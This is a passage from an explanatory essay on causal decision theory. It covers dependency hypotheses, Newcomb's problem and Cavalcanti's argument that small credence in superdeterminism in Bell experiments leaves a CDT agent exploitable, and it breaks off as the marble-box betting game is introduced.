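# Causal decision theory, unlikely causal hypotheses and the agent who can be exploited

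## How does causal decision theory weigh a causal hypothesis the agent barely believes?

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice that ranks an agent's possible acts by what each would bring about. Since agents are seldom sure what would cause what, it averages over the causal hypotheses they entertain. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), ranks acts by how good the news would be that one was performing them. Philosophers developed CDT in the 1970s and early 1980s, partly in response to a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. In *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009), the physicist Eric Cavalcanti wrote that CDT had since become close to a consensus, but he thought this consensus faced a problem involving entangled particles, whose measurement results can stay correlated across great distances. He argued that if an agent follows CDT and gives any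 credence above zero to certain causal hypotheses about these particles, she should, by her own theory, bet against quantum mechanics in games that a laboratory could stage, and no evidence she collects will change that.

A hypothesis that an agent barely believes does not usually have a strong influence on what she does. Whether it can here depends on how CDT averages over causal hypotheses.

### Credence and expected utility

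Decision theorists use two sets of numbers to describe an agent. Her credence in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. Her utility for an outcome measures how much she wants it. The unit is arbitrary, but in problems about money one dollar usually counts as one unit. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if she performs the act.

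Most of the difficulty lies in the phrase "if she performs the act". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who decides not to study for an exam because the effort would be wasted whether the result is a pass or a fail. The student ignores the fact that studying changes the probability of passing. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives numbers for a similar case. The student assigns a utility of 1 to studying and passing, −8 to studying and failing, 5 to passing without studying, and −2 to failing without studying. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, compared with 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying.

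So she should study. CDT and EDT agree on this because, in her case, studying is evidence that she will pass exactly to the extent that it helps her pass.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which an agent's choice is evidence of something it cannot influence, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the closed box only if the predictor expected her to take that box alone. The agent knows all this, and that nobody will now change what the boxes contain.

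| | Closed box holds the million | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In EDT, "the probability of the outcome if she performs the act" is an ordinary conditional probability, her credence in the outcome on the supposition that she does in fact perform the act. If she is 95% confident that the forecast is correct, as in the textbook's calculation, one box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 and two boxes are worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so she takes one box. She would do the same with a far less reliable predictor. According to David Lewis in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, her credence in the million given that she takes one box need only exceed her credence in it given that she takes both by more than 0.001. A predictor who is right 50.1% of the time is reliable enough.

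An agent who follows CDT starts from the fact that her choice cannot put money into the closed box or take it out. Let p be her credence that the million is there. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000p to her and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so both boxes win by $1,000 whatever p may be. (Agents who take one box do tend to go home much richer, to which Lewis replied that the riches "were reserved for the irrational".)

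### Dependency hypotheses

An agent is often unsure what depends causally on her choice, though in Newcomb's problem this is clear. A general theory therefore has to handle her uncertainty about causes as well as her uncertainty about everything else. Lewis proposed a rule for this in *Causal decision theory* (1981). He divided the possibilities into dependency hypotheses. Each is a complete account of which outcomes that matter to the agent her present act can influence, and in what way ("a maximally specific proposition", in a phrase of Lewis's that Cavalcanti quotes). Exactly one of these hypotheses is true, and the agent divides her credence among them.

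Write C for credence, K for a dependency hypothesis, and V(A & K) for the value of doing act A when K is true. Lewis's rule is

U(A) = Σ C(K) · V(A & K)

where the sum runs over every K.

Suppose the student gives credence 0.2 to the hypothesis that she would pass whether or not she studied, 0.7 to the hypothesis that she would pass only if she studied, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that she would fail regardless. (She gives no credence to the possibility that studying would make her fail.) Studying is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1. Not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6. These are the textbook's figures again, but the credences are now in hypotheses about how passing might depend on studying, and her choice can't change which of those hypotheses is true.

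Lewis allowed dependency hypotheses to specify chances in order to avoid a problem with earlier versions of CDT. Those versions, due to Robert Stalnaker and to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, weighted each outcome by the agent's credence that it *would* result if she acted. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. There may be no fact about how the coin would land if she took the bet. In that case, neither "she would lose $99" nor "she would lose $100" is true. She gives both a credence of zero, so the ruinous bet gets a value of zero, the same as declining. On Lewis's rule, the relevant K is that the chance of heads would be one half if she took the bet, which gives the bet a value of −99.5.

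Brian Skyrms, who developed his own version at about the same time, wanted to keep such conditionals out of the foundations because he found them ambiguous. His K's describe "the factors outside our influence at the time of decision", as Gallow quotes him, so far as those factors bear causally on what the act leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives his formula in a longer form. In the present notation it is

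U(A) = Σ C(K) · [ Σ C(O | A & K) · V(O & A & K) ]

with the inner sum running over the outcomes O that the agent may influence. The expression in brackets is just V(A & K) written out, so the arithmetic is the same as Lewis's.

Skyrms and Lewis differ on the content of a K. For Newcomb's problem, Skyrms's hypotheses are "the closed box is empty" and "the closed box holds the million". Lewis's are conditional: "she would get nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both", and the corresponding pair of amounts for a full box. Given the rules of the game, each of Skyrms's hypotheses implies one of Lewis's, so the disagreement is hard to see in this case. Gallow proves more generally that the two versions assign every act the same value as long as each K, together with an act, fixes the chances of the outcomes, the agent's credences follow those chances, and one list of hypotheses is a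 finer division of the other.

Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, prefers Skyrms's version to Lewis's and explains in a note how to include rival causal hypotheses among the K's. Skyrms's wording might seem to leave them out, because "Smoking causes cancer" sounds more like a law than a factor. Armendt's smoker is unsure whether a gene explains the link between smoking and cancer, whether smoking itself causes the cancer, or whether Tralfamadorians (aliens from Kurt Vonnegut's novels) are running cancer experiments from afar on people who smoke. Armendt recommends combining each causal hypothesis with the factors that matter if it is true, and treating every such combination as a K. The hypotheses count as outside the agent's influence because nobody can choose which one is true. The sum therefore includes terms for the Tralfamadorian hypothesis, weighted by whatever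 credence the smoker gives it.

### The one difference from EDT

EDT can run over the same hypotheses. Its value for an act is

V(A) = Σ C(K | A) · V(A & K)

where C(K | A) is the agent's credence in K given that she does A. Armendt gets from EDT to CDT by replacing C(K | A) with C(K) and leaving the rest alone. If her act is no evidence about which K is true, the two weights are equal and so are the two values; this is why the student had nothing to worry about. In Newcomb's problem the act is strong evidence about the closed box, and the weights differ a great deal.

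The same substitution gives two kinds of probability for an outcome O given an act A:

causal probability = Σ C(K) · C(O | A & K)

evidential probability = Σ C(K | A) · C(O | A & K)

The evidential probability is the ordinary conditional probability C(O | A), broken down by causal hypothesis. The causal probability leaves out any correlation between the act and the K's. An agent who follows CDT has both. Cavalcanti stresses that she does not dispute the evidential probabilities and fully expects people who take one box to end up with more money. She doesn't base her choice on the evidential ones, though. He points out that wherever the two kinds of probability differ, there are payoffs for which CDT and EDT (which he calls Bayesian decision theory) favour different acts.

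His own illustration is a smoking case. Imagine that smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that a gene disposes people both to smoke and to get the disease. The gene occurs in 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers; nearly all carriers who live long enough get cancer, and hardly anyone else does. Fred knows this. He values smoking at 1 and cancer at −100. The evidential probability of cancer is 0.2 if he smokes and 0.02 if he doesn't, so by EDT smoking is worth −19 and abstaining −2, and he abstains. Now let Fred think it an even bet whether he will smoke. His credence that he carries the gene is then 0.11, halfway between 0.2 and 0.02, and the causal probability of cancer is 0.11 on either act. By CDT smoking comes out at −10 and abstaining at −11. He smokes, and most people's intuition is with him. (Some defenders of EDT, Ellery Eells among them, argue that an agent who reflects on his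 own motives will find that his act carries no further news about the gene, in which case EDT would favour smoking as well.)

We can extend Cavalcanti's example by keeping his figures but letting Fred have some doubt about the gene. Fred gives credence ε to a different story, in which there is no gene and smoking itself raises the probability of cancer from 2% to 20%. Both stories fit the same statistics, so if Fred's own decision is no evidence about which story is true, the evidential probability of cancer is 0.2 for smoking and 0.02 for abstaining whatever ε is. EDT therefore still gives −19 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. Under CDT, the better choice depends on ε. Smoking is better than abstaining by 1 if the gene story is right and worse by 17 if smoking causes cancer, so Fred should give it up once 17ε exceeds 1 − ε, which happens when ε passes 1/18, or about 5.6%.

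Under CDT, but not EDT, two people who agree about every frequency and have the same tastes can still rightly make different choices, because they may divide their credence differently between causal hypotheses that fit those frequencies equally well. I think Cavalcanti's argument depends on this feature of CDT more than on any other.

### When a small credence reverses a choice

Lewis's formula counts every causal hypothesis to which the agent gives any credence, however small. If the agent's credence in a hypothesis K is one in a million, the formula multiplies an act's value under K by one millionth and adds the result to the sum. K therefore affects the comparison between two acts unless both have the same value under K.

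For two acts the condition is simple. Suppose A is better than B by an average of G if some hypothesis H is false, and worse than B by L if H is true, and let the agent's credence in H be ε. Then

U(A) − U(B) = (1 − ε) · G − ε · L

and H reverses the choice, from A to B, exactly when ε · L is greater than (1 − ε) · G. Solving for the credence gives ε > G / (G + L).

An agent is deciding whether to take a remedy. She is 99% confident that it will do her good worth 5 and 1% confident that it will do her harm worth 1,000. Declining is worth 0. Taking the remedy is worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5.05, so she should decline. The two options are equally good when her credence in the harm is 5/1,005, or just under 0.5%. At a credence of 0.1%, the expected harm is only 1 and the expected benefit is 4.995, so she should take the remedy.

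Whether a credence is small enough to ignore therefore depends on the stakes. With a credence of one in a million, the harm would have to be almost 5,000,000 to outweigh a benefit of 5. If the harm stays at 1,000, the same credence decides the matter once the benefit falls below about a thousandth of a unit. If the two acts are equally good on every other hypothesis, G is zero and any positive credence in H is enough to decide between them.

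None of this is peculiar to CDT. An agent who follows EDT would also decline the remedy, provided that her taking it is no evidence about whether it is harmful, and there is nothing odd about refusing a small benefit because of a 1% risk of disaster. The two theories differ when the same calculation is applied to Fred's situation, where the unlikely hypothesis changes only the causal probabilities and leaves the evidential ones as they were. Such a hypothesis can reverse the choice under CDT, given the same condition on ε, G and L, but makes no difference to it under EDT.

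CDT takes the agent's credences as inputs and requires only that they meet the conditions any credences must meet, so it does not oblige her to take account of every conceivable causal hypothesis. The student gave zero credence to the hypothesis that studying would make her fail, so its term in her sum was zero, and she still followed Lewis's rule. To show that she must take account of every hypothesis, one has to add that she *ought* to give every possibility some positive credence. That is a separate norm, known as regularity, and someone can accept CDT and reject it. Cavalcanti's result is for an agent who gives "any nonzero credence" to the causal interpretations in question, so it does not apply to an agent who gives them none.

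With most hypotheses, an agent has little reason to lower her credence all the way to zero, because experience will lower it enough. If patient after patient takes the remedy and stays well, her 1% credence in the harm will soon be too small to matter at those stakes. But this happens only if the hypothesis predicts something different from its rivals, and Fred's two stories predict the same statistics on smoking and cancer.

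## Why can no run of observations rule the hypothesis out?

Fred's two stories fit the same statistics only while people decide for themselves whether to smoke. A researcher who could assign smoking at random could tell the stories apart, because carriers of the gene would then be about as common among smokers as among non-smokers. There are also rival causal stories about entangled particles, and physicists do choose their detector settings at random. But according to one of these stories, even randomly chosen settings are correlated with the particles' hidden state. If so, randomising cannot show which story is true.

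### Two detectors with three settings

The simplest version of the experiment comes from the physicist David Mermin, whose *Quantum Mysteries for Anyone* (1981) describes a device in three unconnected parts. A source in the middle sends two particles in opposite directions, each towards a detector. Each detector has a switch with settings 1, 2 and 3, and gives one of two readings when its particle arrives. Mermin's detectors flash red or green, but philosophers who took up the case usually call the readings yes and no. On every run the experimenter sets both switches at random, so all nine combinations of settings are equally likely. She may wait until the particles have left the source before setting the switches.

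A long record of runs has these features:

- When the two switches are on the same setting, the readings always agree.
- When they are on different settings, the readings agree in 25% of runs.
- Each detector, taken alone, reads yes half the time on every setting.

Schwarz's *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)* describes the physics behind the device. The particles have a property called spin, and each detector contains a magnet that its switch turns to one of three orientations. The spins of an entangled pair come out opposite when measured along the same direction, so one detector swaps its yes and no to make the readings agree. The orientations are 120 degrees apart, so quantum mechanics gives a probability of cos²(60°), or 1/4, that the readings agree when the settings differ.

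### Why the particles can't simply carry instructions

The obvious way to explain perfect agreement on equal settings is to suppose that both particles leave the source with the same instruction set, a list that fixes the reading for each of the three settings. A pair with the list YYN makes both detectors read yes on settings 1 and 2 and no on setting 3. Any mixture of the eight possible lists gives perfect agreement whenever the switches are set alike.

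The trouble starts when the settings differ. A list has three entries and only two possible answers, so at least two entries must match.

| Instruction sets | Pairs of settings on which the readings agree |
|---|---|
| YYY, NNN | 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3 |
| YYN, NNY | 1 and 2 |
| YNY, NYN | 1 and 3 |
| YNN, NYY | 2 and 3 |

Let w be the share of pairs that carry YYY or NNN, and let r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃ be the rates of agreement on the three pairs of different settings. The lists in the top row of the table contribute to all three rates and every other list contributes to exactly one, so

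r₁₂ + r₁₃ + r₂₃ = 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w

The sum is at least 1, so at least one pair of settings must produce agreement a third of the time or more. The observed rates add up to only 3/4, so no mixture of lists can produce them if the mixture is the same whichever settings the experimenter chooses.

### What the proof assumes

Write λ for the hidden state of the particles, meaning everything about them that bears on the readings. Let x and y be the settings on the left and right, and A and B the readings. The proof needs two assumptions:

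local causality: P(A | x, y, B, λ) = P(A | x, λ), and likewise for B

statistical independence: P(λ | x, y) = P(λ)

Under local causality, once λ and the left-hand setting are given, nothing at the right-hand detector makes any further difference to the left-hand reading. Physicists often split this condition into parameter independence, which concerns the right-hand *setting*, and outcome independence, which concerns the right-hand *reading*.

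If local causality holds, the particles must carry lists. Suppose that both switches are on 1 and that, given λ, the left detector reads yes with probability p and the right with probability q. By local causality, the two readings are independent given λ, so they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This equals 1 only if p and q are both 1 or both 0. Perfect agreement therefore requires λ to fix the reading in advance, and the same argument applies to settings 2 and 3.

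Statistical independence enters when the three rates are added. Runs with the switches on 1 and 2 are one sample of particle pairs, runs on 1 and 3 are another, and the proof takes both to contain the same mixture of lists. Waegell and McQueen (2025), in *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories*, interpret the assumption in just this way, as the claim that random sampling gives representative samples. If half the apples in a large pile are red and someone sorts the pile into two boxes at random, about half the apples in each box should be red. (Other authors prefer the name "measurement independence", as *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) does.)

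John Bell proved in 1964 that quantum mechanics conflicts with assumptions of this kind, and physicists have since tested them many times, usually through a related inequality that combines four correlations. In the early experiments, detectors missed many of the particles, so the ones they registered might have been a biased sample, or the two sides were close enough for a signal to pass between them in time to affect the results. Experiments published in 2015 closed both loopholes at once. In *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper cite one by Giustina and colleagues, who used entangled photons, and think such tests should convince most people that the violations of the inequality are real.

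Statistical independence is harder to test on its own because nobody can observe λ. Experimenters can, however, vary the source of the random settings. Waegell and McQueen mention number-generating algorithms, quantum processes, and light from distant stars or quasars. If a quasar's light picks the setting, any common cause of the setting and the particles' state must date from before the light left the quasar. This makes such a cause much less plausible, but everything in the laboratory and in the quasar still has a shared past. Andreoletti and Vervoort, who defend the idea that statistical independence fails, say their variables belong to a theory of the Big Bang and everything since. Using light from a more distant quasar would not rule out such a hypothesis.

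### Four causal hypotheses

Given the observed statistics, at least one of the proof's assumptions must be false. Cavalcanti lists four hypotheses about the correlations: superdeterminism, retrocausality, nonlocal causation and acausal correlation. He thinks a rational agent should give each some credence.

Superdeterminism, as Bell called it, keeps local causality and gives up statistical independence. Waegell and McQueen illustrate it with goblins. In one of their toy theories, the goblins inspect the particles' hidden state and tamper with the experimenter's brain, or with her random number generator, so that she never chooses settings that would reveal what they are doing. In another, they learn which settings she will choose and prepare the particles accordingly. The goblins move slower than light and only forward in time, so nothing nonlocal happens.

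In Mermin's experiment, the goblins could produce the quantum statistics by biasing the switches only a little. Suppose the source sends out the six lists with one odd entry, such as YYN, equally often, and never sends YYY or NNN. With honest switches, readings on different settings would agree a third of the time. In runs where the settings will differ, the goblins give the pair of settings whose entries match on that list a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/3, and each of the other two pairs a probability of 3/8. Readings on different settings now agree 25% of the time, as quantum mechanics predicts. Averaged over the lists, every pair of settings still comes up equally often, and each detector still reads yes half the time, so the switches look perfectly random to the experimenter. To notice the bias, she would have to know the whole list, but a run reveals at most two of its three entries.

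Suppose an agent believes this story and is deciding whether to set the switches to 1 and 2. The entries for 1 and 2 match on two of the six lists. The causal probability of agreement uses her credences in the lists without updating them on her choice, so it is 1/3. The evidential probability is 1/4, because choosing 1 and 2 is evidence that the particles carry one of the four lists on which those entries differ.

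No other mixture of lists would bring the causal probabilities down to the quantum ones. The causal probabilities use the same weights whatever the agent chooses, so the proof about instruction sets applies to them, and they must add up to at least 1 across the three pairs of settings. The central parallel in Cavalcanti's paper is that weighting causal hypotheses by unconditional credence, as CDT does, has the same mathematical form as assuming statistical independence. A CDT agent who believes that statistical independence is false therefore still has to calculate as if it were true.

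Retrocausality is the hypothesis that the choice of setting affects the particles' state at an earlier time. In *The Burden of Fundamentality*, Cafiero, Molinari and Hance (2026) distinguish it from superdeterminism by the direction of the causal arrow, which runs from the hidden state to the settings in superdeterminism and from the settings back to the hidden state in retrocausal models. In a model by Olivier Costa de Beauregard, for example, an influence travels from one measurement back to the source and then forward with the other particle. Both hypotheses can yield the same correlation between settings and state, but the direction matters a great deal for an agent who follows CDT. If her choice helps to bring about the state, the relevant dependency hypotheses describe how the state depends on what she chooses, and the causal probability of agreement is 1/4, the same as the quantum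 probability.

Nonlocal causation gives the quantum figure too. In Bohmian mechanics, the best-known theory of this type, what an experimenter does to one particle can affect the other at any distance.

The remaining view is that the correlations are acausal, meaning that nothing causes the readings to be correlated. Cavalcanti believes that the causal probabilities then diverge from the quantum ones as they do in superdeterminism, since neither the setting nor the reading on one side influences the reading on the other, though he is less sure of this case. Koberinski and colleagues disagree, because they think CDT should take account of lawlike correlations whether or not they are causal.

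In *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* (2014), the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Adam Caulton divide the possibilities more finely. They consider eight hypotheses and argue that three of them, A2, B2 and C2, create a conflict between CDT and the observed statistics. On A2, the particles carry instruction sets that are correlated with the settings, but the choice of setting does not cause them. This includes both superdeterminism and a brute correlation with no cause behind it. Anyone who accepts the instruction sets but denies A2 has to accept that the experimenter can affect the past. On B2, outcome independence fails and no causal connection accounts for the failure. C2 is the same claim about parameter independence.

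| Hypothesis | Causal probabilities | In Ahmed and Caulton's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Superdeterminism | Differ from the quantum ones | A2 |
| Acausal correlation | Differ, on Cavalcanti's view | B2 and C2 |
| Nonlocal causation | Same as the quantum ones | Not among the three |
| Retrocausality | Same as the quantum ones | Not among the three |

Ahmed and Caulton concede that the conflict does not arise on any version of the many-worlds interpretation, according to which every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch. Waegell and McQueen list the single-world assumption among those that one could drop to save locality. An agent who was certain of many worlds would therefore escape the argument, but merely favouring that interpretation would not be enough, because Ahmed and Caulton extend their result to anyone with credence above zero in A2, B2 or C2.

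### Why the odds never move

By Bayes's rule, an agent who learns some data should update her odds between two hypotheses as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(data | first hypothesis) / P(data | second hypothesis)

If the two hypotheses give the data the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. If they give the same probability to every possible set of data, no data can change the odds. Suppose an agent starts out favouring nonlocal causation by 999 to 1 over a superdeterminism that reproduces the quantum statistics exactly. After a billion runs, she should still favour it by 999 to 1.

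Instruction sets that are *not* correlated with the settings fare very differently. The version that does best against the data has a rate of agreement of exactly 1/3 on different settings, compared with 1/4 for quantum theory. Suppose the agent watches 100 runs with different settings and sees 25 agreements. The odds of uncorrelated instruction sets against quantum theory change by a factor of

(4/3)²⁵ × (8/9)⁷⁵ ≈ 1/5

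After 1,000 runs with 250 agreements, the odds have fallen by a factor of about 13 million. Mermin was right to say that a million runs would be more than enough to rule out chance, since by then the factor has over 7,000 digits.

The experiment can change the agent's credence in superdeterminism, but not the odds between superdeterminism and nonlocal causation. Suppose the agent begins with credence 0.5 in uncorrelated instruction sets, 0.499 in nonlocal causation and 0.001 in superdeterminism. The experiment all but eliminates the instruction sets, and the credence they lose is divided between the other two hypotheses in proportion to their starting credences. Credence in superdeterminism doubles to about 0.002, but nonlocal causation is still 499 times as probable.

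### Does superdeterminism really fit the data equally well?

Cavalcanti argues that repeated observation cannot change the agent's credences because every observation is compatible with all four hypotheses. But observations can favour one compatible hypothesis over another. Ten heads in a row are compatible with both a fair coin and a two-headed one, but they favour the two-headed coin by 1,024 to 1. The argument therefore requires the hypotheses to give the observations the same *probability*, and whether superdeterminism meets this condition depends on how the agent specifies it.

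Suppose she thinks only that the settings and the particles' state are correlated somehow. This alone hardly limits the statistics. Cavalcanti points out that in the four-correlation experiment, if the mixture of states can vary with the settings, the measured quantity could lie anywhere between −4 and 4, whereas the maximum in quantum mechanics is about 2.83. In Mermin's experiment, she might treat every rate of agreement on settings 1 and 2, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Each possible number of agreements in 100 runs then has a probability of 1/101. In quantum theory, the probability of exactly 25 agreements is about 0.092, roughly nine times as high. The ratio grows to about 29 for 250 agreements in 1,000 runs, and to about 920 for 250,000 in a million.

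The vague hypothesis therefore loses credence, but far more slowly than uncorrelated instruction sets do. The agent may also have had some credence from the start in a sharper hypothesis, on which the correlation is exactly what is needed to produce the quantum frequencies. The odds of this sharp hypothesis against quantum theory never change. She must have held this credence before she looked at the data, because choosing the figure of 25% afterwards to make the hypothesis fit would use the same evidence twice. The sharp hypothesis also has no explanation of its own for its numbers, which come from quantum theory, and this is a reason to give it a low initial credence.

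Waegell and McQueen distinguish three types of superdeterminism, which rely on finely tuned initial conditions, on statistical flukes, or on laws that forbid certain combinations of settings and states. Much the same happens with the fluke type. They imagine a world in which the quantum correlations hold in only half of all cases, and laboratories happen to have seen only that half. Without further assumptions, a million such cases in a row would have a probability of one in 2 to the power of a million, and the data would refute the theory for all practical purposes. A defender can make the data unsurprising by adding the postulate that this fluke has occurred. But before anyone looked, the postulate was as improbable as the data it accounts for, so its initial credence should be just as low. Initial conditions picked only because they give the right results run into a similar problem. Laws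 that forbid certain combinations can avoid it if the quantum frequencies follow from them.

Ciepielewski, Okon and Sudarsky have constructed an explicit model in which every point of space contains its own internal copy of the universe, and every copy follows Bohmian mechanics. If all the copies start out alike, a particle's state contains information about every detector setting anywhere, and the model reproduces the predictions of quantum mechanics. In a second version, the copies need not start out alike, because the dynamics make them converge. Ciepielewski, Okon and Sudarsky don't regard the model as a serious competitor to the usual interpretations, and Waegell and McQueen doubt that they have shown clearly how statistical independence fails in it. But the argument about credence needs only a hypothesis that gives the data the quantum probabilities, and this one, though very strange,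 appears to do so.

Other superdeterministic models may depart from quantum theory in ways an experiment could detect. Sabine Hossenfelder proposed tests in 2011, though Waegell and McQueen do not find the existing proposals compelling. If a good test found no deviation, the models that had predicted one would lose credence, just as the uncorrelated instruction sets did, but the credence of models that agree with quantum theory everywhere would not change.

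Koberinski and colleagues raise a different difficulty, this time for A2. They say that Ahmed and Caulton's instruction sets are noncontextual, meaning that they fix each measurement's result regardless of which other measurements accompany it, and that a theorem of Bell, Kochen and Specker rules out noncontextual theories of entanglement. This may well be a problem for A2 as a general theory of quantum phenomena. (Waegell (2026) argues in *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality* that superdeterminism is contextual in most cases.) The difficulty does not arise for Mermin's three settings, because the goblins with their biased switches produce all the observed frequencies from ordinary lists.

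### Fine-tuning and overfitting

Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens argued in 2015 that classical causal explanations of these correlations, including superdeterministic ones, have to be fine-tuned. An experimenter at the left-hand detector can't tell from her readings how the right-hand one is set. In a superdeterministic model, the hidden state influences both settings and both readings, so one would expect her readings to carry some trace of the distant setting. That trace is absent only if the model's parameters have exactly the right values.

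Suppose the source in the goblins' experiment sends YYN in 20% of runs and NNY in about 13%, instead of a sixth each, and nothing else changes. When the left-hand switch is on 1, the left detector now reads yes in 52.5% of runs if the right-hand switch is on 2, and in 53.75% if it is on 3. An experimenter who watched the left detector for long enough could learn the setting of the right-hand switch. Nobody has ever observed this, so the goblins must keep the lists in balance, which is a weakness of the experiment.

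Spekkens later helped to test the complaint experimentally. Daley, Resch and Spekkens (2021), in *Experimentally adjudicating between different causal accounts of Bell inequality violations*, compared causal models by how well they predict new data. A very flexible model can overfit, meaning that it fits chance fluctuations in one set of data and then does worse on the next. In their Bell experiment, a class of models that included some superdeterministic ones overfitted relative to a model with an ordinary causal structure and quantum parameters. They concluded that experiments can, after all, test the plausibility of superdeterminism.

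In *Comment on "Experimentally adjudicating between different causal accounts"*, Hance and Hossenfelder (2022) replied that very few superdeterministic models belong to the class in question, and that a model which overfits isn't necessarily a bad one. They also claimed that a model that can account for strictly more statistics than another tends to overfit by comparison. In *Reply to "Comment on 'Experimentally adjudicating between different causal accounts'"*, Daley and Resch (2024) denied that this is generally true, and maintained that overfitting can be a fair reason to prefer one model to another.

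Bayes's rule penalizes a model that overfits for its flexibility, just as it penalized the vague hypothesis for spreading probability over every possible rate of agreement. The experiment is therefore evidence against superdeterministic models with free parameters. A model with the quantum frequencies built in lacks this flexibility, so its fraction in Bayes's rule remains 1.

### Where superdeterminism stands

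Few physicists take superdeterminism seriously. Cavalcanti gives it very low credibility, though as far as he knows it is the only one of his four hypotheses fully compatible with causes working forwards in time and no faster than light. Bell did not expect to see a serious theory of this kind, but added, "But I do not have a theorem about that" (quoted by Waegell and McQueen).

The oldest objection is that superdeterminism would make science impossible. Tim Maudlin compares the superdeterminist to a defender of the tobacco industry who blames the link between smoking and cancer on a common cause. Shown a randomised trial on animals, the defender insists that the randomising itself somehow put the cancer-prone animals in the smoking group. If statistical independence failed everywhere, no sample would be evidence for anything beyond itself, and physicists would have no reason to trust the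 quantum statistics either. Superdeterminists therefore usually confine the failure to experiments on entangled particles. Waegell and McQueen accept that this is consistent, since the same coin tosses could sort patients fairly in a drug trial and still be correlated with the particles in a Bell experiment. But they want superdeterminists to explain why the exception exists. They also think the theory is conspiratorial, because experimenters in such a world would be systematically deceived about which experiments they can perform. They call it "pre-scientific" because it has produced no confirmed new predictions and has not moved beyond toy models.

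Cafiero and colleagues are harsher, arguing that defenders of the simpler superdeterministic theories answer objections like Maudlin's by claiming that these theories describe the most fundamental level of physics, where ordinary standards of independence need not apply. In their view, that claim has to be justified, and a theory for which it is merely assumed to fend off criticism is closer to metaphysics than to science. They grant that a more developed model, Invariant Set Theory, at least includes an attempt to justify the claim, but they find its metaphysics confused.

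Researchers do not even agree on how to define superdeterminism. Waegell and McQueen count every theory that systematically violates statistical independence as superdeterministic, and they argue that retrocausal theories need not violate it if one follows causal order instead of temporal order. Cafiero and colleagues think retrocausal theories do violate it, and they define superdeterministic theories as those that treat the measurement settings as variables that depend on the hidden state. In September 2026 Waegell was still working out the standard a theory must meet to count as not superdeterministic.

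For an agent who follows CDT, the direction of the causal arrow matters more than the definition, because the direction determines whether her causal probabilities agree with the quantum ones. Conspiracy, fine-tuning and bad metaphysics are reasons for her to start with a very small ε. They do not change the probability that the sharp version of superdeterminism gives to any observation, so no number of further runs will make ε smaller.

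## How does the game turn the hypothesis against the agent?

An ε that no evidence can lower costs an agent nothing until she faces a choice that depends on it. Cavalcanti set out to design such a choice. He thought Newcomb's problem had stayed controversial partly because its versions were so far-fetched that nobody ever had to act on a decision theory in one, and he wanted a case that an ordinary quantum optics laboratory could stage. His opponents are philosophers who think that causal and evidential probabilities can differ permanently. (Huw Price has argued that the two should tend to agree. If he is right, CDT and EDT give the same advice in the long run, and the game has nobody to exploit.)

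### The same formula in two subjects

To use CDT, an agent has to know which events her act can influence. In Newcomb's problem she can't influence the contents of the closed box because they lie in the past. Relativity also rules out influence on any event that a signal from her, travelling no faster than light, could not reach. It doesn't rule out smoking changing Fred's genes, but genetics gives him no reason to think it does. Cavalcanti says that agents should use their best scientific theories to decide what they can influence, and should decide it the same way in every problem.

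Now suppose that a payoff depends on two results, one on each side of the boundary. Alice chooses setting x and gets result A. A distant detector has setting y and gives result B. A dependency hypothesis K specifies everything outside her influence that bears on the results, so once K and y are given, neither her setting nor her own result makes any further difference to B. (If her own result did, she could influence B by way of A.) The causal probability of the two results together is then

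Σ C(K) · P(A | x & K) · P(B | y & K)

A physicist who accepts both assumptions of Bell's proof has a local hidden-variable model of the experiment, in which the probability of the two results is

Σ P(λ) · P(A | x, λ) · P(B | y, λ)

These formulas differ only in their letters. In the physicist's version, the unconditional weights P(λ) express statistical independence, and the separate factors for A and B express local causality. An agent who follows CDT gets the same weights and factors because she ignores correlations between her act and things she cannot influence. Her causal probabilities therefore obey Bell's limits under any hypothesis that puts the far result beyond her influence.

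Newcomb's problem is a simple case of the formula. The predictor takes the place of the distant experimenter, with only one setting available, and B is the forecast. The probability of B then doesn't depend on Alice's act, so she takes both boxes.

Cavalcanti (2008) had put the parallel between CDT and local hidden-variable theories more bluntly in a talk at the Perimeter Institute, *Newcomb's problem and Bell's theorem*: "Both have too strong a prejudice about the causal structure of the world".

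### The marble boxes

Cavalcanti first describes his game without any quantum mechanics. Alice is in a room in Amsterdam with a long row of sealed black boxes numbered 1 to N. Each box has a red button and a green button. When she presses one, the box releases a marble of that colour, marked +1 or −1, and then does nothing more. Bob, a game-show host, has a matching row of boxes in his studio in Brisbane. Alice's friend Charlie is there to make sure the game is honest. He presses buttons at random on Bob's boxes at the same moments as Alice presses hers.

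For each pair of boxes with the same number, Bob multiplies the two marks. The product is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. He sorts the products by colour, Alice's first, takes the average for each of the four combinations, and works out a score:

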